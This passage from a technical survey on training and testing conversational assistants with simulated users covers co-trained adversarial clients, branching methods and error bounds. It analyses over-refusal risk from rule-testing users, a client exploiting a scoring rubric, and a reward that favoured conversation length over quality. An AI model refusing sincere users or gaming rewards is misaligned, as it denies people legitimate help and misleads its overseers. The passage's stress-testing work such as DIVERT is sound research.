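Here $r_d(n)$ is the judge's score (zero for client messages), $C(n)$ is the set of next messages in the tree, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. At the end of a conversation, the value equals the score. A coach reply wins a preference pair if its values are at least as high as the other reply's on all three skills and higher on at least one.

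The client's pairs reverse this rule. Suppose three client replies to the same coach message lead to values of (2, 2, 4), (4, 4, 5) and (3, 1, 5). Training makes the first and third replies more likely relative to the second, because the coach did worse after them. The first and third do not form a pair, because each was harder for the coach than the other on at least one skill.

This signal contains no information about how real clients behave. The main safeguard against absurd clients is therefore that training discourages the client model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The coach's reference is updated each round, but the client's stays fixed at the version from before co-training. Long and colleagues argue, without testing this, that updating the client's reference too would let small distortions accumulate until the client defeated the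 coach without resembling any plausible person.

The client stayed fluent but became much more emotional. The judge classed 13.5 percent of its messages to the original coach as emotional before co-training, and 82.5 percent with the round-8 client. Ambivalent messages fell from 80 to 14 percent. The scoring rules penalize a coach who gives advice or asks about change while a client is upset, so the client could easily lower the score by becoming upset. This exposed a weakness of the coach under this rubric, which may not be what real clients find hardest to get help with. By round 13, the emotional share had fallen to about half.

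Long and colleagues compared the coach from round 12 with GPT-5.5, which had the scoring rubric in its prompt. These are average scores over the three skills, with the co-trained coach's score for ambivalent clients worked out from its overall average:

| Simulated client | Co-trained coach | GPT-5.5 with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Round-8 client from co-training | 4.25 | 3.33 |
| Emotional | 4.21 | 4.14 |
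| Resistant | 3.88 | 3.79 |
| Ambivalent | 4.62 | 4.69 |

Almost all of the coach's lead came from one client it had trained against. The other three clients were played by another model under different instructions, and the coach's average lead with them was about 0.03 points. Its advantage in avoiding errors such as unsolicited advice was much broader. Such errors made up 0.33 percent of its sentences across all four clients, compared with 12.5 percent of GPT-5.5's.

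The same problem affects the test of whether the client needed to learn. After 12 rounds, a coach trained with a frozen client reached 3.10, while the co-trained coach reached 4.25. Long and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen client no longer producing situations in which the coach's alternatives differed much in quality. However, they compared the two coaches using the round-8 client, which only the co-trained coach had encountered in training, so some of the difference may be due to familiarity.

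A practitioner of motivational interviewing, who did not see the judge's scores, agreed with its preference in 62 of 80 pairs. Agreement fell from 90 percent in round 3 to 65 percent in round 9, then rose to 75 percent in round 12. These pairs had the largest score differences, so agreement on other pairs could be lower. All the clients in the study were simulated.

### Do harder users make better assistants?

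The most direct test found the opposite. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give emotional support. The simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score is the reward. A harsher version of the user accepted 33 percent of the assistant's strategies, compared with 52 percent for the standard version, and revealed less about its feelings and needs. Wang and colleagues trained assistants with each version, with and without written reasoning before each reply, and tested them with both:

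| Simulated user in training | Written reasoning | Score with standard user | Score with harsher user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harsher | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsher | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with the harsher user gave worse results even when the test used that same user. Without written reasoning, the assistant barely improved on the original model's score of 13.3 with the standard user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak assistant too little feedback to discover what works. But the user also supplies the reward, so the harsher version changed both the conversation and the grading. A difficult user with a separate judge might have hurt the results less.

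Training with masked customers did not produce better assistants in Bao and colleagues' experiments either. Four-billion-parameter assistants trained with masked replies did worse than those trained with complete replies in 22 of 24 comparisons on τ²-bench, and scored 7.2 points lower on average overall. On a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, better credit assignment for individual turns helped at least as much as a harder user. A two-billion-parameter assistant trained with complete replies and turn-level credit succeeded with 72.9 percent of heavily masked customers, compared with 72.0 percent for one trained on such customers with ordinary GRPO.

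Supervised fine-tuning gave a more favourable result. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a three-billion-parameter model only on conversations with cooperative users, and another on data that included all four uncooperative behaviours. Average success across cooperative users and the four difficult kinds was 78.8 percent for the first copy and 86.9 percent for the second. Success with cooperative users alone did not drop, at 91.6 percent for the first and 93.5 percent for the second. In fine-tuning, the assistant imitates finished conversations, so it doesn't have to discover how to handle a difficult user by trial and error.

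The experiments suggest that difficulty helps as long as better replies still score higher than worse ones in training. The frozen health-coaching client had become too easy for this, while the harsher emotional-support user was probably too hard for the model's starting ability. No experiment varied difficulty in small steps to find the best level, and all of them tested the assistants on simulated users. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on people, but they compared kinds of simulator, not levels of difficulty. The closest human test is in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, where the assistant trained partly with less cooperative personas completed more tasks, by a margin that could be due to chance.

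### Rule-testing users and over-refusal

In safety training, a rule-testing user can check whether an assistant keeps to a rule over several turns, including after an initial refusal. For this, the antibiotics rubric would need a fourth criterion: if the user wants antibiotics without a prescription, the assistant declines and explains how to see a prescriber. Without the requirement to explain, an assistant could earn full marks by refusing everyone.

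The proportion of rule-testing users also matters. Suppose 60 percent of them ask about doses, but only 10 percent of sincere users do, perhaps because they have lost a leaflet. If half the users in training are rule-testing, they make up 86 percent of those who ask about doses. If only one in a hundred real users is rule-testing, they make up about 6 percent of those who ask after release. An assistant that learned to treat the question as a warning sign would then misjudge about 94 percent of the people who ask it.

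Developers can reduce this risk by including sincere users who ask the same questions and giving low scores to responses that refuse them. They also need to report results for ordinary users separately, because an average over mostly hostile conversations could hide the harm.

When Shim and colleagues' simulated users make unavailable requests, the assistant must decline what it cannot do and still complete the rest of the booking. This is a mild test of whether learning to decline makes an assistant refuse legitimate requests too. Training that included uncooperative users raised success in these conversations from 61.2 to 85.7 percent without lowering success with cooperative users, as over-refusal would. However, the users making unavailable requests were sincere, and the assistant had no reason to suspect them. Shim and colleagues also found that existing assistants gave up too readily.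 On τ-bench, where an assistant can transfer a customer to a human, uncooperative users led to so many transfers that the researchers excluded the eight tasks in which a transfer was correct.

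## Branching from a shared prefix

In the health-coaching study, the coach learned from comparisons between several replies to the same client message. This is an example of branching, in which a program replays a conversation up to some turn and continues it in several ways. The shared part is called the prefix, a return to its end is called a reset, and the different continuations are called siblings.

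In the antibiotics case, the prefix might contain the question about the leftover pills, the assistant's correct answer, and the user's reply that the pills worked last winter. In one sibling, the assistant might then explain why colds clear up without treatment, while in another it might give in.

Gao and colleagues point out that resetting a language model is trivial, because the developer only has to give it the partial transcript again. The simulated user also needs its hidden intent, its persona and any running state, such as how impatient it has become. If the assistant uses tools, the program must restore their state too, or the assistant in one branch might look for a booking that it had cancelled in another. Before every user message, Nakash and colleagues save the transcript, the state of both models, the tools' database and the random seed.

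Siblings should normally keep the same hidden intent. If the program drew a new one at the reset, the user's goal could contradict what the user had already said.

### What to vary

A developer can branch on the assistant's reply, the user's reply or both:

| What varies | In the antibiotics case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | After the user insists, one reply explains and another gives in | Which reply is better? |
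| The user's reply | After the correct first answer, one user accepts it, one insists and one reports the strep test | Does the assistant behave well however the user reacts? |
| Both | Two wordings of the first answer each meet several user reactions | Which reply works better across the likely reactions? |

When only the user's reply varies between branches, a difference in scores doesn't show that the assistant did better in one branch. A user who accepts the answer leaves the assistant little to get wrong, and different criteria may apply to each branch. To learn how to respond to an insistent user, the assistant needs a second branching point after the user insists, with alternative assistant replies.

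### What the difference between two scores estimates

Suppose the assistant gives reply $a$ to transcript $s$ in one sibling and reply $a'$ in the other. It then follows its current policy $\pi$ to the end of both, and the conversations earn final scores $R$ and $R'$. With no discounting and a single score at the end, the definition of the Q-value gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R' \mid s, a'] = Q^{\pi}(s,a').$$

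Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R' \mid s, a, a'] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a').$$

The difference between the two scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-value between the first replies that diverge, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Gao and colleagues base their training method, REFUEL, on this result, which lets them assign credit to a single turn using only scores for whole conversations, without a second network to predict the eventual reward.

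Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant can answer the opening question with a bare "no" or with an explanation. After the bare answer, 60 percent of simulated users insist, compared with 20 percent after the explanation. The current assistant gives in to everyone who insists, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. The Q-value is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the bare answer and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for the explanation.

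The difference of 0.2 is an average over many pairs of siblings, and no single pair can show it. The explanation scores 0.5 higher in 48 percent of pairs, the same in 44 percent and 0.5 lower in 8 percent. The difference also depends on the assistant's current weakness. Once the assistant has learned to hold firm, both answers score 1, so the developer has to collect new pairs as the assistant changes.

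The estimate is unbiased only for the simulated user. If real people insisted 40 percent of the time after either answer, the true difference would be zero, but the simulated pairs would still average 0.2. Adding branches reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't correct errors in the simulator or in the judge's scores.

### Training on the difference

To turn these differences into an update, Gao and colleagues look for a new policy that raises the expected Q-value without moving far from the current one. The best such policy is

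$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi}(s,a)}}{Z(s)},$$

where a larger $\eta$ permits larger changes. $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it, since it adds up a term for every possible reply, but it is the same for both siblings. Solving for the Q-value and subtracting one sibling's equation from the other's removes it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}\right).$$

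The left side is unknown, but the score difference estimates it. The loss is the squared gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right)^{2}\right].$$

Least squares fits the average of noisy targets, so the individual differences don't have to be accurate. In the example above, with $\eta = 1$, the target is to multiply the odds of the explanation relative to the bare answer by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

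Each round of REFUEL works as follows:

1. Draw an opening message from a dataset, a conversation length $H$ from one to five turns, and a branching turn $h$ no later than $H$.
2. Have the current assistant and the simulated user hold a conversation of $H$ turns.
3. Reset to turn $h$, sample a new reply from the assistant, and continue to turn $H$.
4. Score both conversations with a reward model and record the difference.
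5. After doing this for the whole dataset, minimize the loss, then start the next round with the updated assistant.

The original conversation serves as one of the siblings, which saves compute. If a five-turn conversation branches at turn 4, the second sibling needs only two new assistant replies.

Gao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for two rounds, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulated user. GPT-4 then compared the trained assistant with the untrained one in 500 test conversations with the same simulated user. The trained assistant won 55.2 percent of comparisons at the first turn and 58.6 percent at the fifth, averaging 56.6 percent over all five. Another assistant, likewise trained on its own conversations but with branching only at the last turn, averaged 54.2 percent. The margin of error at each turn is about four points, so the benefit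 of branching at earlier turns is modest and uncertain.

When tested as an assistant, the 70-billion-parameter model won 70.4 percent of comparisons at the first turn but 55.4 percent at the fifth. The small trained assistant was ahead of it by the end of a long conversation, but not on average.

### Why a shared prefix reduces noise

Final scores vary between prefixes because some are more promising than others, for example when one user is patient and another is hostile. They also vary among continuations of the same prefix. If the standard deviation is 0.3 between prefixes and 0.2 within one, the variance of a single score is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

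When two replies come from separate conversations, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × 0.13 = 0.26. When they share a prefix, the variation between prefixes cancels, which leaves a variance of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 0.02 therefore takes 0.26 / 0.02² = 650 pairs from separate conversations, but only 0.08 / 0.02² = 200 pairs that share a prefix.

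He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, prove a general version for $K$ siblings, comparing each score with the average of the other $K-1$. With $\sigma_B^2$ for the variance between prefixes and $\sigma_W^2$ for the variance within them,

$$\text{separate: } \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2\right), \qquad \text{shared: } \frac{K}{K-1}\,\sigma_W^2.$$

They also show that branching later never increases this variance, because a longer prefix has already settled more of the outcome. But the useful signal can shrink along with the noise. If the user has accepted the answer and is saying goodbye, the siblings' scores agree because the outcome is already decided.

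He and colleagues tested branching on agents that work with software, which mostly responds to the same action in the same way. With about the same number of scored attempts, branching raised the success rate from GRPO's 62.1 percent to 67.8 percent on a shopping site, from 60.5 to 66.4 percent in a simulated household, and from 24.0 to 29.8 percent on software repairs. The variance in the size of training updates was about half of GRPO's. On software repairs, the share of training steps with usable score differences rose from 71 to 94 percent. Simulated users may respond less predictably than software, which would leave more variation among rollouts from the same prefix and make sharing a prefix less useful.

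Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, divide the variation that remains within a prefix into two parts. Without the weights that relate it to the training update, their result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s, a)\right].$$

The first term comes from real differences between the replies, and the second from chance in what follows a reply. If the assistant in the earlier example gives the bare answer and the explanation equally often, the terms are 0.01 and 0.05, so five-sixths of the variation comes from how the user happens to react. Sampling more replies improves the estimate of the first term, while sampling more continuations of the same reply averages out the second. With one continuation per reply, the estimated difference between the two replies has a standard deviation of 0.32, larger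 than the true difference of 0.2. With ten, the standard deviation is 0.10.

Khomich and colleagues also derive how to divide a budget of continuations among replies. The best number for each reply is

$$n \propto \frac{w\, g\, \sigma}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the prefix in training, $g$ is how strongly the reply affects the model's update, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores after it, and $c$ is the cost of a continuation. A reply whose outcomes vary twice as much should have twice as many continuations, and one whose continuations cost four times as much should have half as many.

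An average over a small group of siblings is an unreliable baseline. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore also compares each attempt with attempts from other trees for the same task. This makes the average steadier but brings back some of the variation between prefixes.

### Full trees

A full tree branches at every turn, so it produces comparisons for both early and late replies. Savage (2025), in *Conversation Forests*, used such a tree to train a simulated doctor. Another language model played a patient with a known diagnosis, based on cases from US medical board examinations. The doctor asked two questions, then GPT-4o read the conversation and proposed a diagnosis. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the diagnosis 1 if it was right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong.

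For every case, the doctor tried four first questions and followed each with four second questions, which produced 16 endings. A first question's reward is the average score of the four endings that follow it. A second question's reward is measured relative to the other second questions that follow the same first question.

Suppose four branches follow each of two first questions. The branches after an open question score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and those after a narrow one score 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so training favours the open question. A second question that scores 0.5 is 0.25 below average after the open question, so training discourages it there. After the narrow question, the same score is 0.25 above average, so training encourages it. This comparison is possible only because the four branches in each group share a first question as well as a starting case.

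Savage then normalizes rewards by depth, comparing first and second questions only with others at the same depth. Otherwise, the 16 second questions would dominate a shared scale.

The share of possible points on unseen cases was:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on separate conversations | Trained on trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

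Training on trees worked better than training on separate conversations for both models, but Ministral's 12.6-point gap is mostly because training on separate conversations made the model worse. Training on trees improved it by only 3.3 points over the untrained model. Savage tried to fix the training on separate conversations by adding supervised fine-tuning beforehand or a penalty for drifting from the original model, but neither helped.

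The trees also received more feedback in this comparison. Savage matched the number of questions the doctor wrote, at 20 per case. A tree splits these into four first questions and 16 second questions, giving 16 graded endings, while separate conversations have ten of each and ten graded endings. Some of the advantage could come from having 60 percent more grades rather than from the shared prefixes. Savage reports no margins of error, and two questions per conversation are too few to show how well the method handles a long interview.

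Three medical providers rated the questions in 100 of the Llama conversations on a scale from 1 (very open) to 5 (yes or no). The tree-trained doctor's questions averaged 2.7 and the other trained doctor's averaged 3.1, a barely statistically significant difference. Savage suggests that trees make it easier to learn that open questions bring out more information. The patients were all simulated, so the study does not show that real patients would volunteer as much.

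The main limitation is compute, because a full tree with $W$ replies at each of $L$ turns has $W^L$ endings. With eight replies per turn, there are 4,096 endings after four turns and more than a billion after ten.

Siblings take less compute to generate than their full length suggests, because the server can store its computations for the shared prefix and generate only what follows. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) does this on a small scale for reasoning tasks. It samples four attempts per problem and branches each one once into two more continuations, for 12 scored attempts. The training step doesn't get the same saving, because each of the 12 is still a separate sequence that includes the prefix.

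### Looking part of the way ahead

A look-ahead tree continues from only one reply at each turn, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than exponentially. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a counsellor for motivational interviewing. At each turn, the counsellor writes several replies, and the program simulates a fixed number of further messages after each. A judge scores the results, the best and worst replies form a preference pair, and the conversation continues from the best one.

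Each look-ahead ends before the conversation does, so the judge scores an unfinished session, which gives a biased estimate of the final score. Choosing the best and worst replies based on one continuation each also rewards luck, because some reply will score highest even if all are equally good. Baruch and colleagues discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1, but chance alone can easily produce a larger difference.

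One experiment trained a counsellor model over seven rounds, either with a look-ahead of five messages or with none. GPT-3.5 played the patients and also judged the sessions. The untrained model averaged 3.45, while the best versions averaged 3.78 without look-ahead and 3.98 with it. The difference between these two versions was not significant on the overall score (p = 0.08), but it was on one of the two questionnaires, which rates the counsellor's relationship with the patient. The version without look-ahead peaked in the fourth round and then declined, while the other reached its best score in the last round.

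In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) vary how many turns ahead the program simulates. Their assistant plays a character in an online game, and the simulated user is a model fine-tuned on players' real chats. At every turn, the assistant's reward is higher the less likely the simulated user is to end the conversation. The assistant writes eight candidate replies, and the program continues the conversation from each one as a tree with two branches per turn. By their formula, the tree extends five turns ahead at the first of ten turns but only one turn ahead at the ninth, because early replies can affect more of the conversation. A reply's value is 30 percent its immediate reward and 70 percent the average reward at the ends of its tree. The program then picks one of the eight replies at random and continues to the next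 turn.

Peng and colleagues report these costs:

| Method | Maximum turns | Approximate tree size | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight replies per turn, no look-ahead | 10 | 80 | 24.2 seconds |
| Full tree | 4 | 4,096 | 144.6 seconds |
| Adaptive look-ahead | 10 | 946 | 39.4 seconds |

With conversations limited to four turns, adaptive look-ahead kept simulated users for an average of 4.11 exchanges, nearly as many as the full tree's 4.20.

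The study also had five experts each hold 20 conversations with every model, without knowing which model they were talking to. Their conversations averaged 4.95 exchanges with the look-ahead assistant and 4.60 with the one trained without look-ahead. The gap was much larger with simulated users, who averaged 5.23 and 4.11. The experts rated the look-ahead assistant 2.77 out of 4 for engagement, slightly below the 2.79 they gave the model before reinforcement learning. Longer conversations without higher engagement ratings suggest that the reward measured conversation length better than quality.

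### Choosing where to branch

A program that cannot branch at every turn needs a rule for choosing where to branch. Gao and colleagues choose a turn at random. A common alternative is to branch where the assistant's next words have high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many possible words. In He and colleagues' shopping task, this rule gave a success rate of 67.8 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for evenly spaced branches and 64.5 percent for random ones. Branching where entropy was lowest gave 60.8 percent, because the continuations from each branch point were nearly identical.

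Khomich and colleagues object that uncertainty matters only if the alternatives lead to different outcomes. The assistant in the antibiotics case might be unsure whether to write "They won't help" or "They won't work on a cold", but the choice makes no difference. It might be fairly sure that it should recommend rest rather than ask about recent tests, although that choice determines whether the strep infection is discovered. Khomich and colleagues use entropy to find candidate turns, make a few trial branches, and then favour turns that the assistant reaches often, where its replies differ in value and where branching takes little compute.

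On Wordle, a word-guessing game played over several turns, the model trained with this method won 85 percent of games, compared with 79 percent for GRPO without branching. A separate test measured how accurately each rule for choosing branching points estimated the value of game positions. The error was 0.52 for this method, 0.57 for entropy and 1.09 for evenly distributed branches. Choosing by differences in value alone did worst, at 1.39, because it ignored how strongly each reply affects the update. On single-turn mathematics problems, the choice of branching point made no clear difference.

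Entropy may have worked well in the shopping task because the agent was unsure at the steps that mattered. Neither study used simulated users, so it is unclear how often this happens in conversations.

The number of siblings at each point also matters. On theoretical grounds, He and colleagues favour many branching points with two siblings each, but the shopping agent did better with four or eight siblings at fewer points (67.8 and 67.9 percent) than with two (64.8 percent).

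Some methods decide which attempts to branch while the conversation is still running. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) scores unfinished attempts every few steps, branches the promising ones, lets others continue and stops the rest. This saves computation, but it might stop an attempt that has just asked a useful clarifying question, because the question can look unpromising until the user answers it.

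Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. The search repeatedly moves to the reply with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1}.$$

Here $Q$ is the reply's average score so far, $P$ is a first guess at its quality, and $N$ and $N_{\text{parent}}$ count the visits to the reply and to the turn before it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. A reply with few visits gets a bonus, which shrinks as the search returns to it. The search expanded 100 emotional-support dialogues into 423, and pairs of high- and low-scoring sibling replies became training data.

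Human evaluators compared 100 of these pairs. They thought the high-scoring reply used the better strategy in 61 percent of cases and the worse one in 15 percent. They found it more empathetic in 46 percent and less empathetic in 33 percent. The high-scoring replies were also about a quarter longer, which may have influenced both the judge and the evaluators.

The values from a search of this kind measure something different from REFUEL's. The search favours continuations that have already done well, so a high value shows that a good continuation exists, though the assistant in training may not yet be able to produce it.

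### Branching on the user's reply to find failures

DIVERT, the method of Nakash and colleagues, tests customer-service assistants by branching at user messages. It begins with ordinary simulated conversations. A language model reads one of them and picks the user message whose replacement would most change the assistant's behaviour. DIVERT then resets to that point, generates three alternative messages that keep the customer's goal, and continues with the one least similar in meaning to the original.

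In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and claims to have insurance. The assistant finds no proof and correctly declines to cancel. In the branched version, the customer gives a confirmation number for the insurance, and the assistant cancels the flight even though the airline's record shows no insurance. Repeating the original conversation might never have revealed this failure, because the simulated customer would rarely have given a confirmation number.

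Nakash and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Each version ran 12 conversations per task from τ-bench. The first ran all 12 from the beginning, and the others ran eight from the beginning and branched four. The figures are averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks:

| Version | Failures per 100,000 assistant tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| No branching | 13.6 | 78 |
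| Branching, with the user's next message sampled as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| Branching, with a deliberately different message | 15.8 | 80 |
| Branching, with the least similar of three such messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone found more failures for the same amount of text, but in fewer tasks, since siblings can only cover what follows a prefix the program has already been given. The deliberately different messages offset this loss. Efficiency is the clearer benefit, since the gain in tasks was small, from 78 to 81.

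The method was also efficient with fewer conversations. On the airline tasks, two full conversations and four branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks using 1.0 million tokens, while six full conversations per task exposed failures in 40 tasks using 1.1 million. A branch in these tests used about 20 percent fewer assistant tokens than a full conversation, which saved more tokens than it took to choose the branching point and write the alternatives.

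If the replacement messages drifted from the customer's goal, some failures would be the simulated user's fault. A judge model found that 25 percent of the replacement messages in the airline tasks did not pursue the task's purpose, compared with 28 percent of the originals. Both figures are high enough to cast doubt on some of the failures.

DIVERT looks for unusual messages at sensitive moments, so the failures it finds do not measure how often an assistant fails. For the same reason, a developer who trained on its branches could not treat the score differences as unbiased estimates for the ordinary simulated user. Training on too many invented confirmation numbers could also make the assistant distrust real ones, and too many rule-testing users can have a similar effect.

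## Where the prefixes come from and how long to simulate

Branching can compare replies only at the prefixes a developer supplies. If the assistant makes no mistake in any of those prefixes, the comparison cannot show which reply would best correct one. The developer therefore has to decide who writes the shared part of the conversation, and how many turns to simulate after it. Prefixes come from three main sources:

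| Source | User's messages | Assistant's replies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real conversations | Real people | An earlier or different model | The assistant in training would have replied differently |
| Prefixes written to order | A writer or model following a plan | The same writer, or the assistant in training | Only as realistic and varied as the plan |
| New conversations with the current assistant | A simulated user | The assistant in training | Errors in the simulated user |

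### Learning from another model's history

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the current assistant wrongly approves taking the leftover antibiotics in 5 percent of its first replies, and the model in the logs never did. After release, one user in twenty will be following up on bad advice, perhaps by asking how many pills to take. The assistant should then withdraw its answer, but it gets no practice at this from the logs, where the user's second message always follows a correct first answer. It could score perfectly on the logged prefixes and still respond to its own mistake by recommending a dose.

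Logs contain another model's mistakes. The WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues used for training date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the replies come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A developer also cannot replace a reply in the middle of a log and keep what follows. If the new reply explains why antibiotics don't help, and the logged user then complains that the assistant gave no reason, the conversation no longer makes sense. A developer can add one new reply to a logged conversation, but needs a simulated user to continue it after that.

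Gao and colleagues avoid this covariate shift by having the current assistant write the prefixes, so mistakes appear in them about as often as the assistant makes them. But mistakes become rare as training succeeds. If the assistant approves the pills only once in a thousand conversations, a training step with 64 starting points will seldom include that mistake, and the assistant will get little further practice at correcting itself.

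Prefixes generated with the current assistant can also make the simulated user less realistic. Suh and colleagues point out that a learned simulator is trained only on certain kinds of conversation history. As the assistant changes, it can lead the simulator into conversations unlike these, where the simulator's messages become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit the errors. A logged prefix keeps the history close to the simulator's training data, at least for its first message.

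Writing prefixes to order gives the developer control over rare situations. A developer could write a hundred conversations in which the assistant has just approved the pills, and train it to retract. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply the same idea to opening messages. They start with a detailed description of an image, divide it into separate details and hide some of them, choosing important ones more often. A model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant then questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and writes a final description $y$ for an image generator. With $M$ as the set of hidden details, the reward is

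$$u = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in M} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the final description includes it and 0 if not. Because the developer knows exactly what is missing, a useful question earns a measurable reward.

In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped participants match reference images significantly better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. Training from openings written to order can therefore benefit people, but the study doesn't show whether such openings work better than real ones, because it compared the trained assistant with an untrained one.

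*MAIGO* (2026) scripts the user's messages to reveal a task's requirements one at a time in a fixed order, while the assistant writes its own reply to each. The assistant therefore trains on histories that contain its own earlier replies, and learns to respond as it would if the history were cleaner. The user's messages can be scripted because each one adds a requirement regardless of what the assistant has said. Scripting would not work for the antibiotics case, where the user's objection depends on the assistant's answer.

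### Two bounds on accumulated error

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound for each kind of mismatch. The first compares the assistant in training, $\pi$, with the model that wrote the logs, $\pi'$. Let $J$ be the expected total reward of a conversation with $H$ turns, numbered from 0, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward for one turn. Then

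$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\left[H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the average distance between the two models' replies at turn $i$, given the same logged history. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible replies. In the example above, the current assistant is 5 percentage points more likely to approve and 5 points less likely to refuse, so the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

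The second bound concerns one assistant with real and simulated users:

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\left[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\,\delta_1 + \cdots + \delta_{H-1}\right].$$

The simulator error $\delta_i$ is the same kind of distance, here between what real users would write next and what the simulated user would write next. It is averaged over histories of the assistant's conversations with real people, so a developer cannot measure it from simulated conversations alone.

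The proof of the first bound follows the difference between histories from turn to turn. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two models' distributions of histories before reply $t$. Both start with the same users, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. Users respond to a given history in the same way whichever model produced it, so their messages cannot increase the distance. Only the models' replies can, which gives

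$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta_t \le \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\varepsilon_i.$$

The expected reward at turn $t$ can differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$. Summing these differences counts a deviation at turn $i$ once at that turn and once at every later turn, or $H-i$ times in all. The proof for simulators is the same, except that the assistant stays fixed and the error comes from the users' messages.

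With five turns and an error of 0.1 at each, the sum is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5, so the bound is 1.5 times the maximum reward for a turn. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically. That describes the bound when every turn earns a reward, but not when the conversation has only a final grade. In that case only the distance at the last turn matters, and each error counts once:

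| Turns | Bound with a reward at every turn | Bound with only a final grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 2.0 |

The figures are multiples of the maximum reward. With a final grade, the bound grows linearly, which is the case in Wang and colleagues' experiments because they score only the end result. With a reward at every turn, the bound grows quadratically, partly because more rewards are added up. The bound on the average error per turn still grows only linearly.

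These worst cases assume that every deviation changes the reward as much as possible and is never corrected. In practice, a user who gets a confusing answer may ask again and put the conversation back on course. Quadratic growth also cannot continue indefinitely, because the distance between two distributions is never more than 2. With an error of 0.1 per turn, after about 40 turns the bound exceeds the largest possible difference in total reward.

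In practice, two different models almost never write exactly the same long reply. If every difference in wording counts, the distance is close to 2 from the first turn and the bound is uninformative. The bound becomes informative only if replies fall into broad kinds, such as approving the pills and advising against them, and users react similarly to all replies of the same kind.

The bound for logs also limits differences in either direction, whether the assistant is better or worse than the logged model. A much better assistant can make the bound large, so a large bound is no evidence that training on logs did harm. The theorem limits how much error could accumulate, and experiments are needed to measure the actual amount.

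Suh and colleagues found one sign of accumulation. They compared an assistant trained with the learned simulator to one trained on role-played users with real openings. The first assistant's lead widened as conversations grew longer when both were tested with the learned simulator, but stayed about the same when they were tested with the role-played users, who remained cooperative throughout.

### Fixed histories compared with live simulation

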